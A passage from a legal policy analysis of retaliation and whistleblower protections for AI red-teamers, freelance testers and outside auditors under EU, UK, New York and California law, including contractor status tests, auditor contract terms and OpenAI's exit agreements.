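In the EU, a person who has suffered retaliation has to sue in a national court under a national statute. Directives bind governments, and the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that an individual cannot enforce one against a private company. Whistleblowers can therefore be left without a directive's protections when their government is late to pass a statute. Germany's statute took effect in July 2023, and in March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered the country to pay €34 million for the delay.

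Under the EU whistleblower directive, once a plaintiff shows that they made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the detriment was retaliation. The company must then prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. In California, an employee must first persuade the court that the report contributed to the punishment. The directive also lists early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as a form of retaliation, so a freelancer does not have to argue that losing a client is like losing a job.

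Member states can protect more kinds of report than the directive requires, and some do. Ireland, where several American developers have their European headquarters, protects reports of likely danger to any individual's health or safety. France protects reports of a threat to the general interest. Germany's statute mainly covers reports of crimes, some lesser offences and breaches of listed rules, so it usually doesn't protect a warning about lawful conduct.

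### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK has left the EU and never had to adopt the directive. Its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, added whistleblower rights to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The 1998 act covers workers in Great Britain, including staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Northern Ireland has similar rules.

The act protects "workers", a wider group than employees. A worker is someone who agrees to do work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of the individual's own business. In *Clyde & Co v. Bates van Winkelhof* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that a partner in a law firm was a worker and could bring a whistleblowing claim after reporting alleged bribery by the head of an associated firm. The act also covers many agency workers. Some people who work away from the company's premises are covered even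 if they don't have to do the work personally, which could help a remote tester whose contract allows a substitute.

The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one type of wrongdoing or danger listed in the statute. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, danger to "the health or safety of any individual", environmental damage and the concealment of any of these. A danger can qualify even if it breaks no law and threatens only one person.

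But the danger must have occurred, be occurring or be "likely" to occur. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. This could defeat some warnings about catastrophic risk, because a tester who believes a model has a 2% chance of causing 10,000 deaths does not believe those deaths are likely. The tester's best answer is that the act requires only that someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, not that anyone is likely to die, and that a 2% chance of death already endangers people. SB 53 has roughly the opposite difficulty, because it sets a high threshold for the severity of the harm rather than its likelihood.

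In the United Kingdom, a worker can report to the employer or to an official on a list of "prescribed persons", each with a particular remit. The list includes the regulators for data protection and workplace safety, as well as members of Parliament. Disclosure to anyone else can also qualify for protection, under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. Normally, they must also have raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or concealment. A researcher in London who raised a specific danger with managers without success, and then reported it to an outside safety group, would have an arguable claim. California's statutes would not protect a report to such a group.

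UK claims go to an employment tribunal, which sits without a jury. Dismissed employees must show that the disclosure was the main reason for their dismissal. Workers who are not employees bring a claim for "detriment" instead, and under *Fecitt v. NHS Manchester* (2011) they win if the disclosure materially influenced the employer's treatment of them. A contractor can therefore find causation easier to prove than a dismissed employee. Compensation for lost earnings has no fixed cap, but tribunals do not award American-style punitive damages.

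The most recent reform, the Employment Rights Act 2025, did little for AI staff. It added sexual harassment to the list of reportable wrongdoing from April 2026, but left genuinely self-employed people outside the definition of a worker. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, has proposed covering them. Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has proposed an Office of the Whistleblower with power to set standards, investigate and penalise employers, but her 2022 bill to create one did not become law. Such an office could act on the danger an employee reports, which a tribunal cannot do because it deals only with retaliation.

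### Does the freelance tester have a claim?

| Place | Is the tester covered? | Is the danger covered? | Claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No, only employees are | No | No |
| New York | Yes, unless the tester employs others | Probably | Probably |
| Ireland | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| France | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Germany | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| United Kingdom | Only if a "worker" | Probably | Depends on the working relationship |

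In California, proving that the tester was legally an employee would not be enough for a whistleblower claim. Section 1102.5 also requires a suspected breach of law, and a danger to 20 people falls below the threshold in section 1107.1.

In New York, the developer's best defence would be to dispute causation, for example by showing that it cut several testing contracts that week for budget reasons. That defence would be much weaker if the tester had an email linking the cancellation to the chlorine warning. The developer could also argue that the danger was too speculative to be "substantial and specific", so records of how often and by how much the system exceeded the limit would help the tester.

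Irish whistleblower law excludes matters that it is a worker's job to detect, unless they involve the employer's own act or omission. The exclusion would not apply to the tester's report, because the developer built the system. In Germany, the tester might argue that the developer was defeating the purpose of EU safety rules, but that would be difficult while the EU has deliberately postponed the most relevant ones. The AI Act treats systems that serve as safety components in the water supply as high-risk. If the developer launched the same system in 2028 without the required safeguards, the tester would be reporting a breach and would have a much stronger claim.

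In the UK, a tester who spent most of the year on the developer's projects, used its tools and took instructions from its managers would probably count as a worker. A tester who advertised to the public, set their own prices and tested systems for a dozen companies would probably be running a business with the developer as a customer, and so would have no claim under the act.

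## Contractors and outside auditors

California's whistleblower statutes protect only employees, but someone whose contract calls them a contractor may still legally be an employee. A freelance red-teamer, who attacks a developer's models to find dangerous behaviour, may therefore have a retaliation claim against the developer. This argument seldom helps an outside auditor's staff against the developer, because they already work for the auditor.

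### When a contractor is legally an employee

Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, so their legal status matters a good deal. For Labor Code claims, California has mostly used the "ABC test" since January 2020. Under section 2775, in FindLaw's text, a person who provides services for pay is an employee unless the hiring company proves all of the following:

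- (A) The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- (B) The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- (C) The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* gives two examples for part B. A plumber who fixes a leak in a shop is doing work outside the shop's business, but a decorator who regularly works on a bakery's custom cakes is doing work that is part of the bakery's business.

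Suppose a red-teamer works full time for one developer for a year, checking whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer might satisfy part A if it lets the red-teamer choose the methods and hours. Part B would be difficult to satisfy because frontier developers routinely test models before release and often have employees doing the same job. Part C would be harder because it requires an existing independent business, and a red-teamer with no other clients, advertising or company does not have one. The red-teamer is very probably an employee, even if the contract and tax forms classify them as a contractor. The work also fits SB 53's definition of a covered employee because it consists of assessing a catastrophic risk.

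The removal of contractors from SB 53 doesn't exclude a worker who fails to qualify as a contractor under section 2775, though the developer would reply that legislators removed contractors deliberately. LawAI says only that full-time contractors with a single client could try arguing in court that they are employees. That argument looks stronger than LawAI suggests, because the developer has the burden of proving that they are contractors.

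In *Bennett v. Rancho California Water District* (2019), the California Court of Appeal held that a plaintiff suing under section 1102.5 had to prove they were an employee under the common-law definition, and it sent the case back for a retrial. Workers no longer bear that burden under the ABC test, which began to apply to such claims in January 2020.

A developer might also cite the California Supreme Court's *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025). Wanda Brown, an elected city treasurer, accused the mayor of approving an overpayment of about $77,000. She alleged that the city then cut her monthly salary from $8,000 to $1,404. The court held that section 1102.5 does not cover elected officials, even though Brown received regular paychecks and an employee's tax forms. It relied on the statute's history, which showed that lawmakers were concerned about ordinary staff facing retaliation from their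 managers. The decision does not address contractors, and a red-teamer who takes instructions from a manager is in a very different position from an elected treasurer.

#### The exemptions

Courts usually apply the older *Borello* test, named after a 1989 decision, to occupations and business relationships that are exempt from the ABC test. It weighs many factors, and the main one is whether the company has the right to control how the worker does the job. Others include who supplies the equipment, how long the relationship lasts, whether the company pays by time or by the job, and whether the work is integral to its business. The company still has to prove that the worker is a contractor, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency. The full-time red-teamer would have a good case under *Borello* too.

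A developer might try three of the exemptions:

- The professional services exemption, in the California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 2778* (2024), covers listed occupations such as graphic design and grant writing. Software testing is not among them. The list does include people who contribute content to a "journal, book, periodical, evaluation" or educational work, but the surrounding words suggest publishing and teaching, not attacks on an AI model.
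- The business-to-business exemption has about a dozen conditions. The worker must, for example, advertise to the public, negotiate their own rates and be free to take other clients. A consultant who tests models for several companies could meet them, but the full-time red-teamer could not.
- The exemption for research subjects, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 2782*, concerns people who give individualised feedback on products. It could apply to someone who spends a weekend trying to break a chatbot for a small payment. The person must be free to reject requests without penalty, which a full-time red-teamer usually is not.

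If a staffing agency employs a red-teamer and sends them to a developer, the developer may also count as their employer. In *Curry v. Equilon Enterprises* (2018), a California appeal court declined to use the ABC test to decide whether a company was a second employer, so the red-teamer would probably need evidence that the developer controlled the job.

Even with a strong argument, contractors have to decide whether to report a danger before any judge has ruled on their status.

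### Why the law protects auditors less

A developer cannot fire an outside evaluator who finds that it cut a test short, but it can end the auditing organisation's access, decline to renew its agreement, or give the next model to a friendlier auditor. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations from retaliation, even when they assist a government investigation. The public policy claim does not help them either, because a California appeal court held in *Sistare-Meyer v. Young Women's Christian Association* (1997) that an independent contractor cannot bring one.

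The developer can also press the auditing organisation to punish the evaluator. If the organisation gives in, the evaluator may have a claim against it under section 1102.5, which covers reports of other people's lawbreaking as well as the employer's. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian* (2015), a dental practice dismissed an employee who had told the police that she suspected a colleague of stealing her ring, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in her favour. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could sue an auditing organisation that dismissed them for telling the Attorney General about a developer's breach of SB 53. The organisation, which might be a small nonprofit, could then have to pay all the damages even if the developer had demanded the dismissal.

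### *Lawson v. FMR* and the staff of private contractors

Federal securities law addresses contractors more directly. In the leading decision, *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court extended section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to employees of a public company's private contractors.

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds file reports with the SEC but, like most mutual funds, have no employees. Lawson, a senior finance director who had been with her employer for 14 years, complained that its accounting overstated the cost of running the funds, which could have raised the fees investors paid. She said reprisals forced her out. Zang, a portfolio manager, said his employer fired him for pointing out errors in a draft SEC filing. FMR, the parent company, argued that section 806 protects only the employees of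 public companies, and an appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Section 806 provides that no "contractor" of a public company may discharge "an employee". Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, took this to mean the contractor's own employee, since a contractor can rarely dismiss anyone else's. The remedies supported this reading because they include reinstatement, which only an employer can provide. The Court also noted that Congress had modelled the section on an aviation law that the Labor Department already applied to contractors' staff.

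Ginsburg relied heavily on the collapse of Enron, which had prompted the act. Enron's outside accountants and lawyers had helped conceal the fraud, and some who objected had faced retaliation. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, took a partner off the account after Enron complained about the partner's questions. The brokerage UBS PaineWebber fired a broker who had advised some Enron employees to sell their shares, within hours of a complaint from Enron. Ginsburg thought it implausible that Congress had studied these events and then left accountants and lawyers without protection.

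The dissenters objected that the majority's reading would let a babysitter sue a public company's employee over a report of unrelated fraud. The majority thought such suits unlikely and left the exact limits open. It mentioned suggestions that "contractor" might mean only a business with a lasting contract and that the report might have to concern the contractor's work for the public company.

Lower courts have since narrowed the decision. According to National Law Review, a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a consultant's claim in *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014) because he accused his employer of defrauding a public company but did not accuse the public company itself of fraud. A 2015 ruling quoted in Zuckerman Law's *SOX Protection for Contractors Limited to Disclosures About Wrongdoing at Publicly-Traded Companies* went further, limiting the protection to people who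 are "functionally acting" as employees of a public company and witness its fraud in that role.

#### Would an AI evaluator qualify?

Suppose a publicly traded developer tells investors that outside experts thoroughly test every model before release. An evaluator at an auditing organisation knows that the experts had two days with an unfinished version. The evaluator tells a supervisor that the statement is false, and the organisation fires the evaluator to keep the developer's business.

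This evaluator has a reasonable claim under *Lawson*. The report concerns the public company's own fraud, and the evaluator learned of it while doing the contracted work. If the evaluator had reported only that the model was dangerous, or that the auditing organisation had overcharged the developer, the claim would probably fail.

The requirement to act like an employee of the public company is awkward for auditors, whose value depends on their independence. But the Supreme Court gave independent accountants as its example of people who need protection, so a judge should be reluctant to exclude an evaluator for being too independent. A short engagement is a more serious weakness in an evaluator's claim. Some evaluators also accept no fee, and a court would then have to decide whether an unpaid organisation with a signed access agreement is a "contractor", which the act does not define.

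*Lawson* mainly gives evaluators a claim against their own employer. The Labor Department's rules count as an employee anyone whose employment a covered company could affect, so an evaluator might also be able to sue a developer that demanded their dismissal. The auditing organisation itself has no claim under *Lawson* if it loses a client, because that is not the loss of a job. *Lawson* also doesn't help the staff of an organisation whose only client is a private developer, though the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act might.

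### What an auditor can sue over instead

Most auditors would have to rely on ordinary contract and tort law. The claims below don't require a whistleblower statute, but proving that the developer acted out of revenge is not enough by itself to establish any of them.

| Claim in California | Who could bring it | What they must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of the audit contract | The auditing organisation | A valid contract, its own performance (or an excuse), a breach and a resulting loss |
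| Interference with a contract | An evaluator whose job the developer disrupted, or an auditing organisation whose other clients it drove away | The developer knew of the contract, intentionally disrupted it and caused a loss |
| Defamation | The person or organisation the statement was about | A damaging false statement of fact to someone else, made at least negligently |

A contract claim is the most straightforward, but many commercial contracts let either side leave on short notice, and a developer that declines to renew breaches the contract only if it promised to renew. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but judges seldom let it override an express right to terminate. An organisation that charges no fee would also struggle to prove a financial loss.

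Only an outsider to a contract can be sued for interfering with it, so an auditing organisation cannot bring this claim against the developer over their audit agreement. An evaluator can sue the developer for causing the auditing organisation to dismiss them. If the evaluator's job is at will, however, *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004) requires that the developer also did something independently unlawful. Falsely telling the organisation that the evaluator had stolen model weights could meet that requirement, but a threat by the developer to take its business elsewhere probably would not.

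A developer's false accusation against an auditor could support a defamation claim. Calling an auditor's methods "sloppy" is more likely to count as protected opinion. A well-known auditor might also have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. California courts can dismiss weak claims over speech on a public issue at an early stage, and a plaintiff who loses at that stage normally pays the defendant's legal fees. Auditors benefit from the same rule if a developer sues them over a critical report.

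### When the developer sues the tester

An independent tester who has no agreement with the developer may need a legal defence more than grounds to sue. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation, or who exceeds their authorised access, if the company suffers at least $5,000 in losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that, although his purpose was improper, he had not exceeded his authorised access because he already had access to that part of the database.

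A tester who asks a public chatbot forbidden questions from an ordinary account therefore probably does not break the act. The risk is greater if the tester reaches other users' data or the developer's internal systems, or opens a new account after the developer has banned them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California held that a company broke the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. California's own computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, allows similar suits without the $5,000 minimum.

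Copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, with statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. It is doubtful that this covers tricking a chatbot into answering a question it should refuse, since the refusal controls what the model writes and not access to its code. An exemption applies to good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add another for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the main obstacle to such research was companies' control over user accounts, which an exemption would not change. The next regular set of exemptions is due in 2027.

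A developer suing an outside tester could most easily allege a breach of its terms of service, which often ban attempts to get around safeguards, but it would still have to prove damages. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site for reports on hate speech. X claimed breach of its terms and millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A developer can stop a tester without suing by closing the tester's account, which costs almost nothing and gives the tester little to sue over.

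### Proposals for a safe harbour

The organisers of the March 2024 letter wanted developers to promise a legal safe harbour, meaning they would not sue over good-faith research that follows disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, meaning they would not ban accounts for such research. Bommasani and colleagues endorsed safe harbours for outside evaluators in their 2025 report to California's governor. SB 53 did not include one, and Congress has not enacted one.

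Existing protections are partial:

- Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer fraud charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and tests for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.
- In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects testers only at companies that adopt it.
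- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against certain independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse user data or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's disclosure policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

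The EU code comes closest to the protections requested in the letter, because it also covers account bans. But it is voluntary, and an evaluator in California would have trouble persuading a judge there to enforce a commitment made to European regulators.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower legal safe harbour for auditors and researchers who follow established best practices, and want it to avoid leaving a gap in liability. Blanket immunity could protect an auditor whose carelessness let someone steal a model's weights. A statute could avoid this by protecting the testing itself while leaving auditors liable for negligent handling of what they receive.

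### What auditing proposals say about independence and access

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need non-public information, which can include a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Developers currently grant this access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

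To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties to developers and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and developers. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could revoke accreditation for poor work. The paper also calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

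These measures would reduce a developer's power over its auditor, but the paper's eight design principles do not include a right to sue over retaliation. An auditor that lost a contract after an unwelcome finding would still need to base a lawsuit on a promise in that contract.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider a more limited exercise, in which an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own framework. The reviewer could be an accounting firm, a law firm, an evaluation organisation such as METR, or a combination. In the paper's "minimalist" version, the developer publicly discloses only that a review took place and does not delay any release because of the findings. In the most demanding version, the developer publishes a summary, gives detailed results to key stakeholders and refrains from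 certain actions until it complies in key areas.

Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, though fear can also make them censor themselves. Lawmakers could protect such reports by adding accredited auditors to the recipients listed in California's whistleblower statutes, at least for conversations that are part of an audit.

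#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may sign contracts before they know the standards.

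Because the commitment is voluntary, an auditor that a company rejected or dropped would have no obvious way to enforce it in court. A company could also replace a critical auditor with a milder one in January and still meet the reported requirement to have an outside auditor. Unless the accord's detailed rules deal with this, the auditors' protection will depend mostly on the contracts they sign this month.

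### The case against treating auditors as whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws protect people who risk their jobs to say something their employer does not want to hear. The case for protecting auditors may be weaker, because their clients pay them for criticism and should expect it. Auditors also get access by promising confidentiality, and developers might share less if any auditor could report what it saw to the authorities. An unscrupulous auditor could even threaten to report a client to avoid being replaced.

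AI auditors pose a security risk because they may see information that would help someone steal a model or defeat its safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

The argument about payment is much weaker. The large fees Andersen earned from Enron gave it a reason to keep quiet. California also protects whistleblowers whose job is to find faults. Section 1102.5, as quoted by the California Supreme Court, protects an employee's report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". It would be odd to protect a developer's own tester but not an outside tester who finds the same fault.

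Confidentiality justifies limiting who can receive a report, but not leaving auditors unprotected when they go to a regulator. A law could protect disclosures to the Attorney General or a federal agency, require secure handling, and exclude leaks to competitors and the press.

The risk that auditors would use reports to keep their contracts is harder to remove. If every adverse finding made an auditor difficult to replace, some auditors would produce findings for that purpose, and developers would have trouble replacing incompetent ones. A law could instead forbid retaliation against individual evaluators and stop developers from cutting off access during an audit without cause, but let developers choose a different auditor next time.

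Financial regulation suggests a way to discourage AI developers from dropping auditors who raise safety objections. When a public company in the United States changes its accounting firm, it must tell the SEC whether the two had significant disagreements, and the departing firm states in a letter whether it agrees with what the company reported. A similar rule for AI developers would let a regulator see that an auditor had left after objecting to a release, without forcing the company to keep that auditor.

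### Contract terms that would give an auditor a usable claim

Until the law changes, an auditor has to get its protection from the developer before the audit starts. The most useful terms would be these:

1. The developer grants a specified level of access to named models until a fixed date. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" invites a dispute over what is reasonable.
2. The developer may end the audit early only for listed reasons, such as a serious security breach by the auditor, and must give those reasons in writing. If it ends the audit within 90 days of an adverse finding, it has to prove that the finding was not the reason.
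3. The full fee remains payable if the developer ends the audit without one of those reasons. An auditor that charges nothing needs a fixed sum instead.
4. The auditor may publish its conclusions after giving the developer, say, 30 days to correct factual errors and identify trade secrets. The developer cannot veto the conclusions.
5. The auditor and its staff may report suspected breaches of law and serious dangers to named public authorities.
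6. The developer will not ask the auditor to remove or punish anyone for a finding made in good faith, and the staff may enforce this promise themselves as third-party beneficiaries.
7. The developer authorises the agreed tests and promises not to sue over them under computer misuse, copyright or contract law.

The payment term can make a large difference. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $1.2 million for a six-month audit, in equal monthly instalments, and ends it after four months because it dislikes an early finding. If the contract let either side leave on 30 days' notice, the auditor would receive at most another $200,000. With the payment term, it could claim the remaining $400,000, minus any costs it saved if the contract requires that deduction. An unpaid auditor with no fixed sum in its contract might recover almost nothing. California courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance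 between businesses unless it was unreasonable when they signed, so the sum should be related to the auditor's likely costs and losses.

A safety auditor may care more about finishing the test than about money. A judge might hesitate to make a developer cooperate with an audit for months, but could more easily order it to restore an account or stop it from blocking a report. The contract should therefore describe access and publication as separate obligations and allow the auditor to seek an injunction to enforce either. It should also require the developer to preserve the tested version of the model, since restoring access is of little use if that version no longer exists.

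## Confidentiality, release and arbitration clauses

An auditing organisation may be able to bargain over its contract, but most employees sign whatever the developer gives them. A tester who joins a developer typically promises to keep its information confidential and to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. When the tester leaves, the developer may offer severance pay in exchange for a release, which is a promise not to sue. Confidentiality clauses usually cannot stop a report to the government. Courts are much more likely to enforce releases and arbitration agreements, so these are greater obstacles to a retaliation claim.

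### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned by working there. That equity was likely worth millions of dollars, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes.

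Piper then obtained the documents. In two cases the offer expired after seven days, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one former employee refused to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling his shares. This was a serious threat because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, and staff relied on sales the company organised.

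Most people signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused, and his refusal helped make the terms public. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, but said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman had signed some of the documents containing it.

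On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce the agreement's ban on criticism unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee, NBC Los Angeles reported. A former employee who spoke out because of the memo would have a good promissory estoppel defence if OpenAI went back on these promises.

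The duty of confidentiality remained. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was about a Microsoft product test, and suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers kept them from saying more.

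#### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 it emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their law firm set out four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The ban on criticism had no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
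- Employees had to keep agreements secret even if the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

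According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, no SEC action over the complaint has become public, and Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements. OpenAI expanded its internal policy on raising concerns in January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith.

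OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It said it dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni in September over the handling of sensitive information. Dropping the ban on criticism therefore removed only part of the pressure to keep quiet. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

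### What overrides a confidentiality clause

The complaint against OpenAI relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. As eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* sets it out, "no person" may impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, and so does threatening to enforce one. (There is an exception for some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality.)

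The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards, much as OpenAI's allegedly did. The SEC also doesn't have to show that a clause stopped anyone from reporting. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to get its lawyers' permission before discussing them. The SEC knew of nobody whom KBR had stopped from reporting, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty (KKC, *Rule 21F-17 Violations*).

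An employee can rely on the rule as a defence, but only the SEC can penalise violations of it. The rule covers only possible securities violations, so a tester who wants to report a missing evaluation to the SEC needs to connect it to something the developer told investors.

#### Immunity for trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, as reproduced in GovInfo's *Economic espionage*, a person is immune from criminal and civil liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be "solely" for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. Someone who sues over retaliation can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file it under seal.

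The immunity covers contractors and consultants, whom California's whistleblower statutes leave out. Employers must mention it in any contract about confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that doesn't can still sue the employee for misusing a trade secret, but cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages courts award for deliberate misuse.

The immunity does not cover a report of danger if the person making it does not suspect a violation of law. Suppose a tester tells California's Attorney General that a model can help people make a virus, and includes secret details of its training, but does not suspect that anyone has broken the law. If the tester is a covered employee, Section 1107.1 prevents the developer from using a confidentiality contract against them. But a state law cannot block a federal trade secret claim. The developer might find such a claim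 embarrassing and have trouble showing any loss from a confidential report. The tester could avoid the problem by leaving out the training details or by identifying a law that the developer may have broken.

#### California's rules

Section 1107.1 bars a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to one of the recipients the section lists. It also bars the developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. Because the first ban covers enforcement, it should apply to contracts that employees signed before 2026. According to FindLaw's text, the developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing each year.

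Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code has the widest reach, because it does not limit who can receive the information. An employer may not use a separation agreement to stop an employee from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include any conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The employer must give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would just meet that requirement if the seven days included no public holiday.

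| Rule | What the person can disclose | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible securities violation | SEC staff |
| Trade secret immunity | A suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| Labor Code section 1107.1 | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority and certain colleagues |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | A suspected breach of law | Any government agency and certain colleagues |
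| Government Code section 12964.5 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone |

### Talking to the press or a safety group

A former tester who told a journalist that a large developer had ignored its own framework could rely on section 12964.5, because SB 53 makes ignoring the framework unlawful. The developer would argue that "in the workplace" refers to how it treats its staff, not to what it releases. The definition is wide enough to favour the tester, but the section also lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. The section would not help a former tester who told a journalist that a lawful model was dangerous.

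A developer also doesn't need an enforceable gag clause to dismiss an at-will employee. A tester dismissed for talking to the journalist would probably have no claim under either Labor Code section, even if a court would refuse to enforce the clause.

Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, which sometimes includes speaking to reporters. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though its decision does not apply to supervisors, according to IT Brew (2024). But a model's danger to the public is usually not a working condition, so the law would more readily protect a complaint about exhausting launch schedules than one about bioweapons.

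In the UK, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act makes any agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure to a journalist or safety group is protected if it meets the act's stricter conditions.

A clause can keep people quiet even if a court would probably find it void. A former researcher with $3 million in vested equity might think there is a 5% chance that the developer could lawfully cancel it. The expected cost of speaking would then be $150,000, plus the fees of a lawyer who could say whether 5% is about right, and the researcher would gain nothing personally from giving the warning.

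### When the developer sues over documents

Employees who take documents to support their warnings risk a countersuit, usually for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets. The outcome tends to depend on how much they took and what they did with it.

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's data before leaving and later brought a *qui tam* suit. She lost, and the company won its counterclaim for breach of her confidentiality agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers. But it held that such an exception would not cover copying on that scale, and Cafasso had to pay $300,000 towards the company's legal fees.

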